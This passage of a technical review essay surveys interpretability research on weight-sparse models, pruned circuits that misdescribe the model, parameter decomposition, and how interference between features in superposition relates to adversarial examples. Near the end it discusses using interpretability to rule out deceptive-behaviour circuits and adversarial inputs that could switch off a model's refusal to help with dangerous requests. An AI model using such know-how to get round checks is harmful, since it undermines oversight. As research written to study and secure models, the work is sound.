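### What sparsity costs

Setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and the model's predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrank the circuits and improved the predictions. The models had between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, and Gao and colleagues say that going beyond tens of millions while keeping the models interpretable remains a challenge.

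Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better training methods could reduce this, but Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to approach the efficiency of dense models. Sparsity also didn't remove superposition completely. In the circuits for harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models.

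To get around the cost, the researchers trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one. "Bridges" before each layer convert one model's activations into the other's, and training encourages the two models to give the same output when a run switches between them partway through. In an experiment with a four-layer dense model, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for whether a string opened with a double or single quotation mark, then used a bridge to carry the change into the dense model. This sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

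Gao and colleagues suggest using bridged models to study interference weights in dense models. The results so far show that some signals in a dense model correspond to signals in the model bridged to it, but not that the dense model connects those signals in the same way.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the main result on a smaller scale but then found reasons to distrust the circuits. He trained two-layer models on simple stories, and the sparse ones had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights. On two of three language tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

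One of the tasks was to continue sentences such as "when mia was at the park," with "she" or "he". Drori then replaced the correct answers with nonsense, so that the next word had to be "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. No sensible model of English follows this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did so with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about ten nodes, but the nonsense circuit was still small enough to be mistaken for a real finding.

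Because of accidental connections, pruning could produce a circuit that behaves in a way the full model doesn't. Suppose that female names raise the logit of "when" by 2 through one node and lower it by 2 through another, so that the two effects cancel in the full model. If pruning keeps the first node and deletes the second, the circuit predicts "when" after female names. The full model doesn't do this, although it contains every connection in the circuit. In the comments on the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition warns that with enough nodes to choose from, one can get almost any result by deleting nodes that would otherwise cancel each other out.

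Pruned circuits for real tasks could also misrepresent the full model. In the full model, an attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and still worked because the information it copied was close to zero everywhere except at the name. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit.

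The pruned circuits failed most clearly on new prompts. Drori pruned a model on sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always had different genders. A circuit can predict the pronoun in these sentences by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only matching the first person's gender still works when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in that case, so it must have relied mostly on the first person. Drori pruned it 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of these gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when the genders matched, so they relied on the second person's gender instead.

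Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas the original procedure set them to their averages. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but he now thinks averages might have been more faithful. Averages would have given circuits of about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter who had run similar experiments was surprised, because they had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits.

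Normalisation may be another source of error. A pruned model writes smaller vectors to the residual stream, and the final normalisation step magnifies them, so a weak push in the right direction can look like a strong one. When Drori held the normalisation at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model and worse in another, so holding the normalisation constant doesn't solve the problem by itself.

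Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but says that his results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. His criticism also doesn't apply to the long-list predictions, because Gao and colleagues tested them on the full model. But a sparse model still has at least about a million weights, and researchers need a way to find the relevant ones. A method that selects only for small size and low loss can pick out a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

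### Dictionaries with few connections

It is also possible to leave the language model as it is and train a dictionary in which each feature depends on only a few others. Drori had tried this earlier in 2025 with the sparsely connected transcoders that Olah and colleagues cite. He used CLTs for the MLP layers of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and SAEs for its attention layers. Each virtual weight *V*(s, t) has a switch *M*(s, t), which is either 0 or 1 and doesn't depend on the input. Leaving out biases and attention, the activation of a target feature is

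a(t) = σ( Σ M(s, t) · V(s, t) · a(s) ), summed over all earlier features s

where σ is the feature's activation function. Training includes a penalty on switches that are on. It also runs the dictionaries in two modes. In the ordinary mode, features read the model's true activations. In the sparse mode, each feature sees only the earlier features it is connected to, and the dictionaries must still reconstruct the outputs of the model's layers.

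Unlike TWERA, Drori's mask can preserve inhibition. It can keep a negative weight that holds a feature off, because removing that weight would switch the feature on at the wrong time and make the reconstruction worse.

The results were modest. In the run Drori examined most closely, the typical live feature had about 100 connections, and one that responds to capitalised words after "of" had 169. The reconstruction improved as he allowed more connections but stayed poor even with many, partly because errors in early layers carried over into later ones. Many features also stopped activating during training, but this happened with ordinary dictionaries too, so sparse connections weren't the only cause.

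Many of the features and connections looked reasonable, but Drori doubted that they gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary SAEs, though he didn't make that comparison. He expected clear benefits only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

### Where does the masked interference go?

A mask changes the dictionary but not the language model, so the model's interference weights still affect its activations. Suppose a feature receives 1.0 from one real source and 0.05 from each active accidental source. If ten of its 200 accidental sources are active, they add 0.5. The mask can disconnect all 200, but the feature then receives 1.0 instead of 1.5. If the missing 0.5 affected the model's later activations, it shows up as reconstruction error. Drori observes that ordinary dictionary features have a long tail of weak connections that can add up to a large effect.

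Training can also hide the loss of a connection by changing the features. The feature's bias could rise by 0.5 to make up for what the accidental sources usually add, or its encoder vector could turn away from them. The reconstruction might then be good, but the feature would no longer represent quite the same thing. So a switch that ends at 0 shows only that this dictionary can work without the connection, not that the connection was interference in the original model.

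Error terms could also hide computation. The sparse mode has none, which is one reason its errors build up. Drori considered adding them back, but worried that training would then make the errors larger so that later features could use the information in them. The connections between features would look sparse, but part of the computation would have moved into terms that nobody can interpret.

The method's mask needs a switch for each virtual weight, which would mean about 47 trillion switches for the largest CLT of the 18-layer model. Drori suggests choosing roughly 1,000 candidate connections for each feature, based on which features are active together, and training switches only for those. Ten million features would then need about ten billion switches. But choosing connections this way could miss inhibition, as TWERA does. If features are overly specific, each would also need more connections.

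Farnik and colleagues (2025) use a softer constraint. They train one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, and penalise the Jacobian between them. The Jacobian's entries are derivatives that measure how much each output feature would change if an input feature changed slightly. The penalty is on the sum of their absolute values, so on any one token a few entries are large and most are small.

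The Jacobian's small entries need not be zero, and its large ones can be in different places on different tokens, because the MLP's neurons switch on and off. Drori's switches, by contrast, are the same for every input. The Jacobian penalty also has no effect on accidental weights into a feature that is off, because a slight change in the feature's input leaves it off, so the derivative is zero. The penalty should therefore make circuits for single prompts simpler, but it doesn't produce a fixed list of connections for the whole model.

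### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition starts from a model's weights, whereas dictionaries describe its activations and leave the connections between features to be worked out afterwards. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) set three goals for the parts: they must add up to the model's original weights, as few as possible should be needed to reproduce its behaviour on any given input, and each should be simple. Their method followed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced earlier in 2025. Both papers mainly used toy models.

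Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete small language model with a method called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition). It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each part *c* reads along one direction, V_c, and writes along another, U_c. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can describe weights in superposition. The sum has the same form as Olah's formula for weight superposition.

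That formula can fail when one weight has two functions. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem in some of their parts, which seemed to do one thing when the input pointed along the reading direction and something unrelated when it pointed the opposite way. They added a penalty on how often each part is needed, which encourages training to split such parts.

To decide which parts are needed, a separate network gives each part an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at every token. The method then runs the model with part *c* at strength

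m = g + (1 − g) · r

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with importance 1 always stays fully on. A part with importance 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between, and the model's output should stay the same whatever its strength. Training tests this with random values of *r* and also with an adversarial search for the values that change the output most.

When two parts cancel each other, a test that removes all the unneeded parts together could class both as unneeded. VPD allows every combination of removals, so it also tests switching off only one of the two. That changes the output, so both count as needed. Drori's nonsense circuit would probably fail a test of this kind, because restoring some of the deleted nodes would spoil its predictions. The parameter decomposition researcher who commented on Drori's post recommends such tests for pruned circuits too.

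The same requirement could help to build global explanations. Without it, a method could invent a separate part for every training text and use each part only on its own text. This would reproduce the outputs perfectly without describing anything about how the model works. If unneeded parts really are harmless in any combination, explanations of different prompts can be merged. Let S₁ be the parts needed on prompt x₁ and S₂ those needed on prompt x₂. A model that contains both sets should still behave correctly on both prompts:

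f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

where f(x | S) is the output on prompt x with only the parts in S. Researchers could then start from single prompts and combine them into descriptions of larger and larger domains. Averaged attribution graphs offer no such guarantee.

### How well the parts reproduce a model

The largest model in which researchers have decomposed every layer this way has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the embedding and unembedding matrices, which hold more than half of the parameters. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were in use at the end, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. Earlier work had applied the stochastic method to one layer of GPT2-small.

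The table gives the loss with different parts switched on, always without the remainder Δ. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Parts switched on | Loss (nats per token) | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts on, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
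| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

These shares roughly match or exceed the tenth recovered by the SAE for GPT-4, which replaced only one layer. The comparison is rough because this model is far smaller. The table also suggests that the parts with zero importance still help collectively, since the loss is 0.10 nats higher when they are switched off completely than when they are left at random strengths.

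Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with per-layer transcoders and CLTs on the model's MLP layers. When each method used its usual training objective, VPD had a lower loss for the same number of active units. When all the methods used the same objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent advantage, although its performance depended less on being tested under the conditions it was trained for. It was also less prone to splitting general features into overly specific ones.

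VPD can also decompose attention layers, which transcoders leave out. Many of the parts it found there span several heads. In one layer, a part that responds to some forms of "to be" at the current token interacts with parts that respond to earlier tokens. Together they detect phrases such as "it is".

There is some evidence that the parts are useful for changing the model. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one part by hand to change which emoticons the model predicts. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, results improved when the author trained just the one part whose description mentioned only German. These are single cases, but they test the parts more directly than checking whether their descriptions sound sensible.

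The main weakness appears under adversarial testing, which searches for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded parts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting output distribution and the original was 0.83 nats after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320.

Interference can cause some of this. Suppose that 9,800 unneeded parts each add a little noise to a logit, with a standard deviation of 0.01. When all of them are on, the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. A search that keeps only the positive ones can push the logit up by about 39. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't want complete robustness, because an unrestricted search could break even a correct decomposition by exploiting such noise. They restrict the search by requiring it to make the same choices for a whole batch of texts. The output still changed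 drastically, and they suspect a much more robust decomposition is possible.

It is unclear whether explanations from this decomposition can be merged as intended, and the paper leaves open how much robustness that would require. The paper's online announcement describes the approach in stronger terms, as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". The published results are for a 67-million-parameter model, and it is unknown how much compute the method would need on much larger models or how robust it would be.

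### Interference between the parts

Decomposing the weights doesn't remove the overlap between directions. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish a part's importance from its activation, which is how strongly the current input points along the part's reading direction. They note that superposition makes many parts active without making them important.

The problem returns when we ask how the parts work together. If an earlier part writes along U and a later part reads along V, the virtual weight between them is V · U. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that these virtual weights will contain the same kinds of interference as those between features. The residual stream of the decomposed model has 768 dimensions, so the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.036. With about 10,000 parts in use, there are up to 50 million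 pairs.

On a single token, the 205 needed parts form only about 21,000 pairs, so Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs for particular prompts, with the needed parts as nodes, much as Ameisen and colleagues did with CLT features. They say these graphs don't yet explain the model's full computation, because the nonlinear steps between parts remain unexplained. Even a perfectly robust decomposition would guarantee only that the parts for different prompts can be combined, and would not determine which connections between them matter.

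VPD would also have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model uses them all at every token of every prompt, as a comment on the announcement acknowledges. This is because VPD tells circuits apart by finding inputs on which one is needed and another isn't.

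## Can safety analysis ignore interference weights?

Olah and colleagues suggest in a 2025 note that safety analysis can ignore interference weights for some purposes. These weights connect features in the actual network, but training doesn't favour them, so a study of a model's alignment, meaning what it has learned to do, might set them aside. A study of its robustness would have to include them if, as one hypothesis holds, they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network fail.

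Olah and colleagues were "not fully convinced" that safety analysis can ignore interference weights, though they thought it quite likely, or at least likely that these weights matter much less for alignment than real ones. They added that this may be the pivotal question in whether global analysis is possible. For example, Elhage and colleagues hoped interpretability could one day support the claim that none of a model's features for deceptive behaviour take part in certain circuits. But nearly every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight, so such a claim is almost always false if interference weights count as part of a circuit.

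### What the argument assumes

Setting interference weights aside seems to require four assumptions:

1. If a model has learned a harmful behaviour, the weights that produce it helped to reduce the loss in training.
2. Researchers who measure the loss will find that those weights are helpful.
3. Weights that are useless on the training data don't matter on new data.
4. Nobody is choosing inputs to exploit the weights that the analysis leaves out.

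The assumption about learning is the safest. It covers a useful mechanism that turns harmful in a new situation, because the mechanism's weights are still real weights, not interference weights. It doesn't cover harmful behaviour that comes from noise, which the model hasn't learned in the usual sense.

Finding the helpful weights is harder, because the loss criterion depends on an average.

### Harmful on average, useful in rare cases

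Suppose that a feature for household cleaners has a weight of 1 to the word "Warning". In 99% of the places where the feature is active, the text is about ordinary cleaning and "Warning" is never the next word. In the other 1%, someone is about to mix two products that give off a toxic gas, and "Warning" is always the next word. The exact formula for helpfulness, with the feature's activation at 1, gives these values:

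| Context | Share of cases | Model's probability for "Warning" | Helpfulness of the weight (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cleaning | 99% | 2% | −0.013 |
| Dangerous mixture | 1% | 20% | 0.865 |
| All cases | 100% | 2.2% | −0.004 |

The weight is harmful on average, so the loss definition classifies it as interference. But without it, the probability of "Warning" in the dangerous cases falls from 20% to 8.4%. An analyst who discarded the weight would underestimate how often the model gives the warning.

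If dangerous mixtures made up 2% of the cases instead of 1%, the average would be about +0.005 and the weight would be real. The weight changes from interference to real at about 1.45%. The model is the same for both datasets, so whether a weight is interference depends on the dataset as well as the weight.

With everything else fixed, the loss on the original dataset is lowest when the weight is about 0.2, so deleting the weight isn't the best correction either. The weight contains a small useful connection and a larger unwanted excess, and a filter that can only keep or delete it must either keep the excess or remove the useful connection.

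It is unclear how common such cases are. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found that single weights typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others, but the tokens a weight helped on may have nothing in common. If it helped on them only by chance, little would be lost by treating it as noise.

The choice of data is especially important for models trained in several stages. A weight that increases reward when a model is trained to act as an assistant may not help it predict ordinary web text. If researchers measure the loss only on web text, they could class that weight as interference even though training favoured it.

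### Do useless weights stay useless?

Training puts little pressure on a model to limit interference between features that rarely occur together, so that interference could appear when features occur in new combinations. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to store two sets of ten features in ten dimensions. Features in the same set always occurred together, while features from different sets did so only by chance. The model learned nearly perpendicular directions for the features within each set, so the remaining overlaps were mainly between features from different sets.

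If the directions in each set are exactly perpendicular and have length 1, each set spans the whole space. The squared overlaps between a feature and the ten features of the other set must then add up to 1, so a typical overlap is √(1/10), or about 0.32. Spreading the same total over all 19 other features would make the typical overlap 0.23. Training has therefore moved the interference to pairs of features that are rarely active together, without reducing the total. A text that combined the two topics would activate features from both sets, so many of these overlaps would cause interference at once.

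Interference would often cause a meaningless error, such as an odd word, which is a reason to think that it matters less for alignment. But a description that left out the interference would predict the wrong output for the text where the error occurs. Elhage and colleagues argue that useful claims about safety need explanations that hold across the full range of training data and outside it.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) gives some evidence that parts of a model that look dispensable on familiar data can matter elsewhere. The paper tests simplified versions of trained models, made, for example, by keeping only the main directions of the vectors that determine where attention heads attend. The simplified models behaved much like the originals on familiar data but less so on unfamiliar data, including code in programming languages that were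 new to the models. They often generalised worse than the originals, so the discarded parts had been useful. However, the simplifications removed directions, not virtual weights that had been measured as useless, so the results are a reason for caution about simplification in general but don't show that interference weights help models generalise.

### How small overlaps could add up to a failure

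Each small unwanted weight that superposition creates gives an adversary a way to influence an output. More training data may not remove these weights, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data.

In the earlier example of 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.032. If every other feature changes by 0.004 with a random sign, the effects on a target feature mostly cancel, leaving about 0.013. If each change instead has the sign that pushes the target up, the total is about 1, as much as if the target feature were fully on. Training exposes the network mainly to random interference, which a slightly negative bias can filter out.

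To test this, Elhage and colleagues calculated damaging changes to the inputs of their toy models, limiting each change to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes, and the increase closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since other convincing theories don't involve it.

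### Changing one to see what happens to the other

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link in both directions. They trained 30 toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions, varying how often the features were active. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability. The one clear exception was a drop in vulnerability when the features formed opposed pairs.

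New models trained on a mixture of normal and adversarial inputs were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one. But the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the overlaps between features seems to matter as well as their number.

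For a trained network, Gorton and Lewis had evidence in only one direction. They used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist perturbations of different sizes. SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, with the same number of active features. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and couldn't think of another explanation. But a robust network's activations might vary along fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

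Gorton and Lewis also counted active SAE features on 100,000 images. In the network's last stage, an average of 126 features were active on normal images and 351 on images altered by a strong, repeated search. A weaker, one-step method raised the average only to 128. One would expect the large increase if the search exploits many overlaps at once. But SAEs may also respond less cleanly to any unfamiliar image, so the count is weak evidence by itself. They couldn't directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, so they couldn't measure how much of the network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

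### Predicting which changes will work

If interference causes a failure, the overlaps between features should predict what the damaging change to the input looks like. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using a task in which a network must find the class with the most evidence. The correct answer comes from adding up the evidence, so they could check whether a change had fooled the network or changed the correct answer.

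All 1,000 attempts to fool the network failed when it had as many dimensions as classes. When classes had to share dimensions, attempts succeeded, and the input changes closely matched those the researchers calculated from the overlaps. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with about zero for random changes.

The arrangement of the classes also helped explain why the same change can fool several networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different seeds arranged their classes differently, and a change that fooled one network fooled another in only 5% of cases. When correlations in the inputs linked all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and the rate rose to 98%.

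Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process images, with a narrow layer before the final classification. One change to an image that made a network mistake a truck for a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship". When the narrow layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects well, with an average correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, but some changes still fooled the networks, so overlap between the classes is probably not the only cause of these mistakes. The two-dimensional networks were much less accurate, at 59% compared with 89%, although a replication with another type of network showed the same trend in overlap with less loss of accuracy.

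A narrow layer isn't always necessary. When the researchers removed it and increased weight decay, the activations used fewer dimensions and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

These experiments concern overlap between directions, which is broader than interference weights. Cats and dogs look alike, so some overlap between their directions may improve predictions, and the loss definition would then count the connection as real. Overlap patterns in the vision transformers were also similar across seeds, unlike the unwanted weights in the simplest toy models. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong et al. (2026) report that interventions based on interference patterns shared by two small language models also changed the behaviour of larger ones. So interference needn't be random even if it has no purpose,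 and someone without access to a model's weights may be able to predict some of it.

### Other explanations of adversarial examples

Some researchers attribute adversarial examples to small changes adding up in any nearly linear network. Others attribute them to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or the shape of the boundaries between classes. These explanations can be compatible with superposition, which would help determine which directions a network is most sensitive to.

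An influential 2019 account by Ilyas and colleagues challenges the proposed division between alignment and robustness more. They argue that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help prediction but that tiny changes to the input can destroy. If so, many of the weights that an adversary exploits are real by the loss definition, because removing them would make predictions on normal data worse.

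To support this, Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network would misclassify them, labelled them with those wrong classes, and trained a new network on the result. The new network classified unaltered images correctly, so the alterations must have contained useful information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis reply that superposition can explain this too, because the alterations combine parts of circuits that are useful in themselves.

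Elimadi (2026) tries to join the two accounts in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* by training toy models on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stand for robust and non-robust patterns. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training made the models drop exactly the 70 weak features. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. Representing fewer features reduced the models' superposition.

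However, the set-up makes this outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones, and the permitted change depended on the length of the whole input vector. At the sparsest level, an average input has three strong features on, each with a value of about 5.7. The adversary can then change the input by a little under 1, which is several times the maximum value of a weak feature, 0.2, so the model can hardly preserve the weak features. The experiment shows that dropping fragile features can reduce superposition, but not that this is the main reason superposition falls in trained image classifiers.

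### What different safety questions require

A description with only real weights can explain a model's main mechanisms on ordinary text. Researchers would need to measure how closely it reproduces the model's predictions and specify which data they tested it on.

To show that a model hasn't learned some rare harmful behaviour, researchers would have to measure helpfulness separately on the kinds of text where the behaviour might appear, using data from every stage of training. They would also have to test groups of weights, not only single ones. Checking many kinds of text would produce many false positives. Even if all 331 million virtual weights of the one-layer transformer were useless, about 8 million would appear helpful on any one kind of text at the usual 95% confidence level. Researchers also can't measure helpfulness in situations they haven't thought of.

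To predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, a description of the model's circuits must include the interference between features that those situations bring together. Researchers also need to test its predictions against the full model on such inputs, because a good match on training text is weak evidence of a good match there.

An analysis of robustness against deliberate attacks can't leave out a weight just because it is small or useless on average. But interpreting each weight isn't necessary if there is a limit on the weights' combined effect, such as a proof that no permitted change to the input can switch off a model's refusal to help with a dangerous request. Adding up the absolute sizes of all the weights would give far too loose a limit, because an adversary can change only the input and can't set every feature independently. A useful limit would also have to account for which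 combinations of features an input can produce.
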